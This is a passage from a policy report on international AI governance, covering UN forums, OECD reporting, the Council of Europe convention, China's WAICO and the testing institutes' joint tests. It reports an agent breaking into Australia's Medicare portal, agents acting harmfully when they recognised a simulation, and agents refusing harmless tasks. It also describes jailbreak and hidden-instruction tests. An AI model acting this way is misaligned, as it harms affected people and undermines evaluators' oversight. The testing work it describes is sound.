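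They still made proposals directly relevant to AI safety. The session's co-chair from Costa Rica wanted countries to work on what she called "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 Dialogue, meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reporting and multilingual testing. Rebecca Finlay, who spoke for the non-profit Partnership on AI, wanted companies to disclose more and the Panel to work with the government testing institutes. She said Secretary-General António Guterres had called the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them.

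A speaker from the Indian technology company Infosys explained why this work is slow. His company had tried to use AI to match one set of rules to another, and found that the same word led to different duties. For example, "transparency" meant that a company could explain how its model worked under an international standard, but keeping logs and other evidence under the EU's AI Act. Governments that want to compare safety tests or incident reports would have to sort out many such differences, which would take specialists months.

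The four areas of convergence mention compatible approaches to governance, but not testing, incident reporting or loss of control, so they offer little basis for citing the Dialogue as international support for specific frontier safety measures.

### The case for a broad agenda, and the critics

The organisers had reasons for a broad agenda. Before the meeting, the Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, said its success would depend on every voice and experience that shaped it, according to the ITU, which also described six months of consultations by region and theme. Her Estonian counterpart, Rein Tammsaar, wanted to make AI a global public good while "ensuring safety by design and meaningful human oversight". The organisers thus treated safety and access as parts of the same project. A narrower agenda would also have given most of the 163 delegations less reason to come, since few of their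 countries build frontier models.

Gill's reason was more directly about safety. If rules differ too much, developers may move their work to countries with weak oversight, and it becomes unclear who is responsible when a system causes harm. Costa Rica's co-chair added that countries with the most computing power also influence which risks and languages researchers study. The Scientific Panel partly supports this with evidence that models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in another.

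These arguments show that wider participation can make AI safer, but a broad agenda may still leave too little time for frontier safety. Testing a model in more languages, for example, won't reveal whether it would resist a shutdown. The organisers could have kept all 163 delegations and still asked for one specific result on testing or incident reports.

Most critics wanted changes other than a narrower focus on frontier systems. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript from the second day, one panellist called for clearer priorities because so much was already happening on AI. He wanted the most affected communities to help set those priorities, and human rights law to provide the common framework. He also thought that new AI processes should build on two decades of internet governance. Finlay objected that a safety standard set by only a few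 people "is not accountable, and it is not safe".

Follow-through was another concern. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on existing commitments. The co-chairs later told members of the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and civil society groups, that momentum still had to be turned into institutional follow-through. A narrower agenda on frontier AI would answer the call for priorities but disappoint those who want rights or development to come first.

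The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed on 16 October 2026, are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They will also lead the consultations on common understandings, so a government that wants testing or incident notification among the priorities should approach them well before May. Costa Rica's list would be a practical starting text because, under it, countries would make their work comparable without having to adopt the same law.

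### What the Security Council can do

Unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member state. The UN Charter gives it the main responsibility for international peace and security. It has 15 members, and each of the five permanent ones, including the United States and China, can veto a decision.

The Security Council has no separate agenda item for AI. In 2025 it discussed the subject under "Maintenance of international peace and security", according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It first met on the risks of AI in 2023, and the United States chaired another meeting in 2024. The presidency rotates monthly, and each president can choose a subject to promote. South Korea chose AI in September 2025, and France did so a year later. The simplest way for a government to get ministers to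 discuss an AI risk in the Council is to work with a country that will soon hold the presidency.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council at France's meeting on 23 September 2026. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei was more specific, asking for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he favoured "narrow" agreements that every state could support. Both men run companies that such rules would affect, so governments should not treat their proposals as neutral advice.

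Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents. But he saw the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries as the bigger danger, and warned against decisions driven by fear. Even the industry speakers agreed more about incident reporting than about what the main risk was.

The governments disagreed more. France called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected new global governance structures and said countries should build their own expertise and share best practices. The meeting produced no international agreement, according to *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* by the Polish broadcaster RMF24.

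The United States seems to object more to a UN role in AI than to talking about safety. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. But his government was already discussing a notification system for serious AI incidents with China, The Times of Israel reported in *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Kratsios also supported sharing best practices, which is one of the purposes the Assembly gave the Global Dialogue.

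A Council decision on AI would most plausibly concern weapons. In 2004, resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could also require states to stop AI developers from helping such groups, which would come close to Amodei's first request. This requirement would not need a new organisation, so it might avoid the main American objection, though any permanent member could still veto it. States can also bring urgent situations to the Council, which would be useful after a major AI incident that one government suspected another of causing. Going to the Council would be a poor way to give a first warning, because the matter would become a public dispute between states.

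### What the ITU and UNESCO can do

The ITU and UNESCO can do slower, more practical work. The ITU sets technical standards for telecommunications, and its members can agree on standards that affect AI, such as ways to label AI-generated images. These are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. The ITU can also host talks, as it did in July 2025, when it and 53 other UN bodies held an AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) describes the event as drawing on about 170 countries. Neither setting standards nor hosting talks gives the ITU authority to examine a developer's model or order a company to report an accident.

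UNESCO approaches AI mainly through ethics. Its members can adopt recommendations, as they did in 2021, and its staff can help a government check whether its laws and institutions are ready for AI. UNESCO uses "safety" broadly, to cover harm to rights, culture and the environment. It is a suitable partner for training regulators or protecting children, but not for tests on hacking or weapons. Its reach is also a problem, because the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026.

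The two agencies lead a working group on AI that connects more than 60 UN bodies. In Geneva, UNESCO's representative reported 623 capacity-building initiatives across the UN, of which only 87 involved more than one UN body. AI tools and research products were far more common than training. States could ask the group to shift some of this work towards AI safety skills, such as reading a test report or responding to an AI agent that has broken into a public system. These skills would have helped in the Australian Medicare case.

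### Military AI

States discuss military AI mainly in two other UN settings. Government experts meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, and the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, discusses both these weapons and wider military uses. States keep military AI separate partly because disarmament diplomats already had their own forums and treaties. Governments also guard military information closely, so leaving military AI out of resolution 79/325 probably made it easier to adopt without a vote. But civilian and military uses overlap, since the same model can find software flaws for a hospital or an army. The Security Council can discuss both together. At its 2025 debate, Guterres renewed his call for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to CADE's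 *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The Scientific Panel also doesn't cover the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain, so a government worried about a state weapons programme that uses AI has to raise it in a disarmament forum or the Security Council.

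## Organisations that only some states belong to

Most organisations that work on AI admit only some states. A small membership makes agreement easier, but states outside have less reason to accept the result. Choosing among these bodies requires knowing which states belong and which are missing, what the members have authorised the body to do, and what it has done on AI safety. Western-led bodies have done more on safety so far, mostly by asking companies to describe their own precautions. WAICO has attracted many developing countries but is only starting work. For talks on AI safety, APEC and the G20 matter mainly because leaders meet there.

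### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD, based in Paris, has 38 members, most of them wealthy democracies. It collects data, compares national policies and adopts non-binding recommendations. It cannot inspect a company or order a government to act.

OECD members adopted a set of AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under one principle, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Countries outside the OECD can sign up to the principles, as Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have done. The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more practical effect than the principles, because the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both follow it closely. Governments also need to agree on such a definition before they can compare incidents.

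The OECD also runs a public monitor that gathers AI incidents from news reports, and in February 2025 it published a common format for incident reports with 29 criteria. The format could save negotiators months of work on an incident notification arrangement. The monitor is less useful for warnings because it depends on journalists finding out about incidents, and no newspaper reported the Medicare breach for about three months.

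The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a separate body with 15 founding members, led by Canada and France. It had its own council and expert groups, although the OECD hosted its secretariat. Many of the same governments therefore sent officials to two sets of meetings on similar subjects. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, members merged the partnership into the OECD's work on AI and kept its name. After the merger, its 44 members were the 38 OECD countries plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

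The six countries from outside the OECD gained an equal place in its AI work. Members of the partnership still have to accept the OECD's principles, and China is not a member. The partnership can therefore help most advanced economies prepare a common position, but it can't bring American and Chinese officials together.

### The Hiroshima process and what companies report

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when Japan held the chair. By the end of October they had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

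Under the code, developers should test systems before and after release, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They should also publish what their systems can and can't do, protect model weights from theft, and share information about incidents. Japan later launched a wider group of supporters, which began with 49 countries and regions in May 2024.

The G7 has no permanent staff, so it asked the OECD to find a way of checking whether companies follow the code. The result was a reporting framework, which opened in February 2025. Organisations fill in a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions cover seven subjects:

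- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it helps people to recognise AI-generated content
- what research it does on safety and on harm to society
- how its work serves wider human interests

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with many Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, and several small firms. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier development the framework covers. Meta and xAI did not report in that round, nor did any Chinese developer.

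The published answers are more useful for learning about a company's procedures than for judging whether a model is safe. A company can explain that it tests for biological risks without giving any model's results, and describe how it would handle an incident without listing past ones. Most answers are free text, which makes companies hard to compare, and the OECD doesn't audit the answers.

In the Medicare case, the framework did not get a warning to Canberra any sooner, because it sets no deadline for telling an affected government. OpenAI had taken part in the framework more than a year before its agent broke into the portal, and Australia is an OECD member. The OECD could make the reports more useful by asking for a few comparable facts, such as the date of the last outside test and the number of incidents disclosed to public authorities. Companies might then be less willing to report,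 since participation is voluntary.

Still, rival companies have answered the same questions in public, and a government can hold them to what they wrote. A regulator could use the questionnaire in a mandatory scheme, with penalties for false answers.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated an AI treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. Unlike the OECD's principles and the Hiroshima code, the treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force.

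Each party must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have rules on transparency, oversight, accountability, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to get information about the system, challenge decisions and complain to an authority.

The convention's obligations closest to AI safety concern risk management. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use and again after a significant change. Each party must also assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The convention doesn't mention specific frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, and it sets no technical threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

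Several exemptions narrow these duties:

- **National security.** A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Defence.** National defence falls outside the convention altogether.
- **Research.** The convention does not cover research and development on systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
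- **Private companies.** The rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures".

The research exemption matters because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. A government might argue that the exemption covered it, while a critic could reply that running an agent on the open internet is the kind of test that can interfere with people's rights. The convention leaves that question to national authorities and courts.

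The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed that day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed in the first half of 2025. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

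Signatories had not yet ratified the Council of Europe's convention when the European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU do so (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Anyone planning to rely on the convention should check the Council of Europe treaty office's current list of ratifications, because a signature does not by itself commit a state to carry out the obligations. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification looks unlikely under a president who rejects global control of AI.

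China took no part in the negotiations. States that did not take part can join by invitation once the convention is in force, but China is unlikely to do so because the convention emphasises democracy. At best, talks between the United States and China could borrow the convention's wording on testing and risk management.

### WAICO's founding agreement and its members

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, places it outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony.

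Reports give its membership as 29, 37 or 38, depending on when they appeared.

| Date in 2026 | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | China and 28 other states | 29 |
| 30 July | Dominica | 30 |
| 31 July | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam | 37 |
| By 9 November | One more state | 38 |

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight states that signed at the end of July. In November, Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying there were 38 members, all of them founding members. That is the best current count, but only 37 of the names are certain because he did not name the latest member.

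Some states must also approve the agreement at home after signing it. China's legislature did so on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's text of the decision, and Brasil de Fato reported that China was the first to ratify (*China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's prime minister had then signed a decree accepting the agreement.

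The Russian business site Klerk reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, and the date probably applies only to the decree. Until this is clearer, it is safer to refer to 38 signatories than to 38 members with full rights and duties.

The 37 known signatories are in Asia, Africa, Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean. They include large developing countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the founders as countries of the global South, though Russia, Belarus and Serbia fit that description poorly.

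No G7 country or EU member has signed. India, Singapore, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also not among the known signatories. Any state can join, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly within the global South.

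The agreement creates two main organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, and it can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. WAICO could therefore start a group on model testing or incident reports without amending the agreement, and a sceptical government could attend as an observer without joining. Kazakhstan's president has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global.

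In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, the researcher Veronika Blablová noted in August that there was little information on WAICO's funding or how it would work.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) lists Chinese pledges of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres with six regional organisations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. WAICO's Council does not control the funding for these pledges. This matters to a prospective member because a state that pays for most of an organisation's work usually has more influence over it than its single vote suggests.

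### The place of safety in WAICO

WAICO's general aims include safety. Members are to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", in the Foreign Ministry's English wording. According to SESEC's summary of the agreement, the organisation will also mitigate risks and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

WAICO's planned work is mainly about development. SESEC lists three priorities: helping countries build AI skills and get access to technology, matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists technical standards, compatible systems and open-source software as main functions. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz reports that the agreement covers AI for civilian purposes only, so WAICO,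 like the UN's Scientific Panel, does not cover military AI.

This order of priorities follows established Chinese policy. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which China (2025) sent to a UN commission on science and technology, gives development and security equal weight. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it can refer to a faulty model, a cyberattack or a threat to the state. Negotiators should ask which of these is meant.

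President Xi Jinping was more specific in Shanghai. According to Chatham House, he called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and wanted AI to remain under human control. Chatham House comments that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. This disagreement about who should supervise AI doesn't rule out cooperation on keeping systems from escaping supervision altogether.

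WAICO has not yet produced a safety test, an incident procedure or a technical standard. It is too early to count this as a failure, because on 9 November the Chinese government was still working to get it running. The early working groups will be better evidence of its priorities than its launch speeches.

Blablová thinks that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing. Chinese companies publish the weights of powerful models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out just before the Shanghai conference. WAICO members are likely to use many of these models because they are cheap and adaptable. Blablová cites studies in which it was easier to get around the safeguards of some leading Chinese models ("jailbreak" them) than those of comparable Western ones.

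Because developers can't recall published weights, a useful WAICO standard would require tests before publication. It would also have to withstand commercial pressure, because many members want fast and inexpensive access to models. The supply of models is also uncertain. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights.

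### China's case, Guterres's remarks and the critics

China presents WAICO as an answer to demands from countries in the global South. Xi promised in Shanghai to help them build AI skills, narrow the AI and digital divides and prevent "new historical injustice in AI", according to Chatham House. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China supported AI governance within the UN framework and would align strategies, rules and technical standards with other members.

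The argument has won some support. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which draws on Reuters, cites an Asian diplomat who says China has been gaining ground in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills. Other members have their own reasons for joining. Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko, for example, expected membership to help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, according to the news agency Interfax.

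UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but he made his widely quoted remarks the next day, at the opening of the World AI Conference. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. As a state agency, Xinhua had reason to quote his warmest words. His second remark applies to WAICO as much as to the G7.

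Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of the speech includes more on safety. According to the summary, Guterres asked for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, praised China's open-source models, and warned that AI could destabilise global security. His presence gave WAICO prestige, but only the UN's member states could give it a formal role in the UN.

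One criticism of WAICO is that it competes with the UN. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, told CEIAS that China is building parallel institutions under its own leadership. He thinks WAICO can have an effect without replacing existing bodies. It can train officials, set standards and create networks, and its members can then promote Chinese approaches elsewhere.

Before the signing, Basu (2026) predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that China would use WAICO to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. On this view, WAICO would work through the UN more than against it. Such coordination is ordinary diplomacy, and EU and G7 governments do it too. The 38 signatories would still need many allies to pass a resolution in the 193-member General Assembly.

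The other objection is that WAICO serves one state, and the evidence for this one is stronger. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, holds the official copy of the agreement and has announced nearly all the known programmes around it. China is also the only signatory with several developers near the frontier. Caster worries that China's emphasis on state sovereignty leaves little room for human rights law, and Basu suggests that a Chinese model might censor discussion of subjects such as the right to protest in every country where the model is used.

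Blablová sees less of a plan in WAICO, which looks to her mostly like a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. Developing countries may also take the benefits without accepting the politics. Basu wrote in May that they had not backed China's proposed institutions. The July signatures made that out of date, but he still seems right that many of these countries value both Chinese technology and human rights safeguards.

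A fair test would be whether the Council ever adopts something China initially opposed, and whether other members come to pay a meaningful share of the costs. The United States has similar advantages in Western-led bodies, since most of their members' large frontier companies are American. But the OECD, unlike the Council, has decades of practice reviewing its own members, including the most powerful.

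### BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, ASEAN and the African Union

Four other groups have texts on AI, but none creates a system for testing frontier models or warning other states of incidents.

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025, its leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro on the global governance of AI. The statement puts the UN at the centre of that governance, stresses national sovereignty and asks for fairer access to technology. It accepts that AI carries risks which governments should reduce, but leaves the method largely to national law. Its main value for AI safety is that India and China both agreed to it, whereas they have not both agreed to WAICO's agreement.

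The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a security and economic group centred on China, Russia and Central Asia. On 1 September 2025 its leaders issued an AI declaration, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces in English. They promised to coordinate rules and technical standards, develop "safe and responsible AI", and balance development with security. A longer declaration from the same summit in Tianjin adds that members will guard against risks and make AI more controllable and reliable, and refers to a roadmap for cooperation agreed in Chengdu that June.

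The AI declaration names nine states and leaves out India, which is also a member of the organisation. All nine have since signed WAICO's agreement. The declaration therefore looks like an early draft of WAICO's programme, which also emphasises infrastructure, training and common standards.

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 as a voluntary manual for organisations that design or use AI. Security and safety form one of its seven principles, alongside transparency, fairness, human-centred design, privacy, accountability and reliability. ASEAN recommends that organisations assess the likelihood and severity of harm and then decide how closely a person should supervise the system. A hospital or bank could follow this advice today, but it would be much less useful to a regulator facing an agent that acts across borders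 without anyone's permission.

The African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, with a plan for 2025 to 2030. The strategy covers the benefits of AI, skills and infrastructure, risks, investment and cooperation. It treats safety broadly, as protection against technical failure, bias, disinformation, job losses and harm to African cultures and rights. This reflects the position of countries that mostly use systems built elsewhere. An organiser who wants African governments at a meeting on frontier risks should explain what they would gain, such as early warning of dangerous flaws in foreign systems.

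### States in more than one camp

Several states belong to Western-led bodies and have also signed WAICO's agreement.

| State | Tie to Western-led bodies | WAICO | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Global Partnership on AI; candidate for OECD membership | Signed | BRICS |
| Senegal | Global Partnership on AI | Signed | African Union |
| Serbia | Global Partnership on AI; Council of Europe | Signed | None of those above |
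| Georgia | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention | Signed | None of those above |
| Kenya | Founding member of the Evaluation network | Signed | African Union |
| Indonesia | Candidate for OECD membership | Signed | BRICS, ASEAN |
| India | Global Partnership on AI | Not among the known signatories | BRICS, Shanghai Cooperation Organisation |

Georgia's commitments contrast the most on paper. It signed a convention based on human rights and democracy in 2024, then the WAICO agreement, which stresses sovereignty and development, in 2026. The two don't conflict directly, since WAICO's members keep control of their national laws. Serbia's early membership of WAICO has drawn more criticism in Europe, where Caster called it a wake-up call.

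Belonging to several groups lets Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya seek training and technology from both sides. Brazil sent a cabinet minister, Esther Dweck, to the Shanghai ceremony while it was still seeking to join the OECD. These governments could also carry practical proposals between the two sides. Kenya, for example, knows the Evaluation network's testing work as a member and could ask WAICO's Council for a working group on the same subject. Brazil could propose the OECD's incident format in Shanghai, where a proposal from a fellow member would meet less suspicion than one from Washington or Brussels.

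## Testing institutes and standards bodies

Kenya's testing experience comes from the Evaluation network, a group of government institutes that study how to measure what AI models can do. Its work shows how technical cooperation can continue when governments disagree about policy. To compare results, two institutes have to agree on how to word the questions and score the answers, but not on how much risk is acceptable. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the network not to take up the question of acceptable risk. The United States rejects new global governance structures for AI but remains a member of the network. China is not a member, but Chinese and American experts write AI standards together in a committee run by two older organisations, ISO and the IEC.

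### The Evaluation network

The network's full name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of a statement of intent that governments issued at the Seoul AI summit on 21 May 2024. Germany and Italy signed that statement but take part only through the EU, and Kenya joined afterwards. The members launched the network in San Francisco that November. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described its members as technical organisations.

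At its launch, the network had no secretariat, voting rules or procedure for admitting members. British and American officials did most of the organising. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members appointed the United Kingdom as Network Coordinator and removed "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting a sharper focus on the science of measurement.

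American politics probably mattered too. The United States had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) six months earlier. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists the American aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". A government with these aims can support a network about measurement more easily than one about safety. But the network's task is also narrower, since measuring what a model can do doesn't settle whether anyone should release it.

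The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. Companies and civil society groups also attended. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members completed their first guidance document, compared testing tools and discussed how to test AI agents.

### The joint tests

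Members have published three joint tests. All three were meant to improve testing methods more than to rate particular models.

| | First test (late 2024) | Second test (early 2025) | Third test (mid-2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for hacking |
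| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Subject | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests | Agents carrying out tasks |
| Languages | 14 in the general knowledge part | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

The United States is not among the listed participants in the second and third tests, though the third used CAISI's version of one hacking benchmark. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers compare models.)

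The first test showed that testers can easily get different results from the same model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes three teams that met weekly and recorded every choice they made. On school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the United Kingdom's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams then shared their code and logs and found that their programs extracted the model's final answer in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. After these differences were corrected, the score in Singapore's test was 96.2%.

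Teams from the United Kingdom, Singapore and the United States gave the same model a reading test that included unanswerable questions. It scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in the Singaporean test and 82.7 in the American test, though no team had made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions. If a law had set a threshold of 80, only the American result would have crossed it.

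**The second test** covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including French and Telugu. Another AI model and human reviewers both graded the answers. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia staffed its part with researchers from five outside organisations. Using outside researchers is a practical option for a country with a small institute.

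On average, the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to get around them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of those attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, the English answers scored about 8 points below the best-scoring other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

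The judge model's ratings differed from the human reviewers' in 18.9% of the Japanese cases and 15% of the Telugu ones. The judge often gave too much weight to a warning in the answer. In one example, a user asked about testing the DNA in a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model being tested explained what the test would require and suggested talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought it helped with an invasion of privacy.

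Human grading has its own problems. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but graded the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer tested it. Most languages also had few reviewers, and the published results come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

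**The third test** assessed agents' actions rather than their answers. In the part on fraud and data leaks, agents received simulated tools, such as a program for sending money, and 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or the request was so vague that the agent might leak data by accident. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.

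The agents passed far fewer tasks than the chatbots had. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't carry it out. Agents were unable to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. In a few cases, an agent realised that it was in a simulation and went ahead with a harmful task, while warning against doing the same in real life.

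Grading agents was also harder. One judge model disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. For example, both judge models treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In the hacking part, the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia started from the same set-up and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect, although instructions had made a large difference in the 2024 reading test, so testers can't assume they know which settings matter. On the easier of the two benchmarks, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five is a sensible minimum for future tests.

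### Who controls a joint test

An institute can take part in a joint test without learning to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the documented role of every member in the three exercises. In each, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya moved from grading answers to designing tasks, and its staff are co-authors of the third report, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in African evaluation projects, where local researchers often supplied languages, data and ideas while foreign institutions controlled the equipment and the framework.

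An institute that has never run a model in a joint exercise will find it harder to check someone else's result, though the documents don't show that Kenya would be unable to repeat the tests alone. The network could let Kenya repeat the Kiswahili part itself, as Japan did with the Japanese part in the second test. The network would need to pay for the computing power and leave Kenya free to publish the results.

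### Agreed practices and open questions

In February 2026 the members published a list of points on which they agreed, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July is more detailed and aimed at outside evaluators. Between them, the two documents ask evaluators to:

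- decide before the test what it is for and exactly which ability it measures
- describe methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and report each test separately
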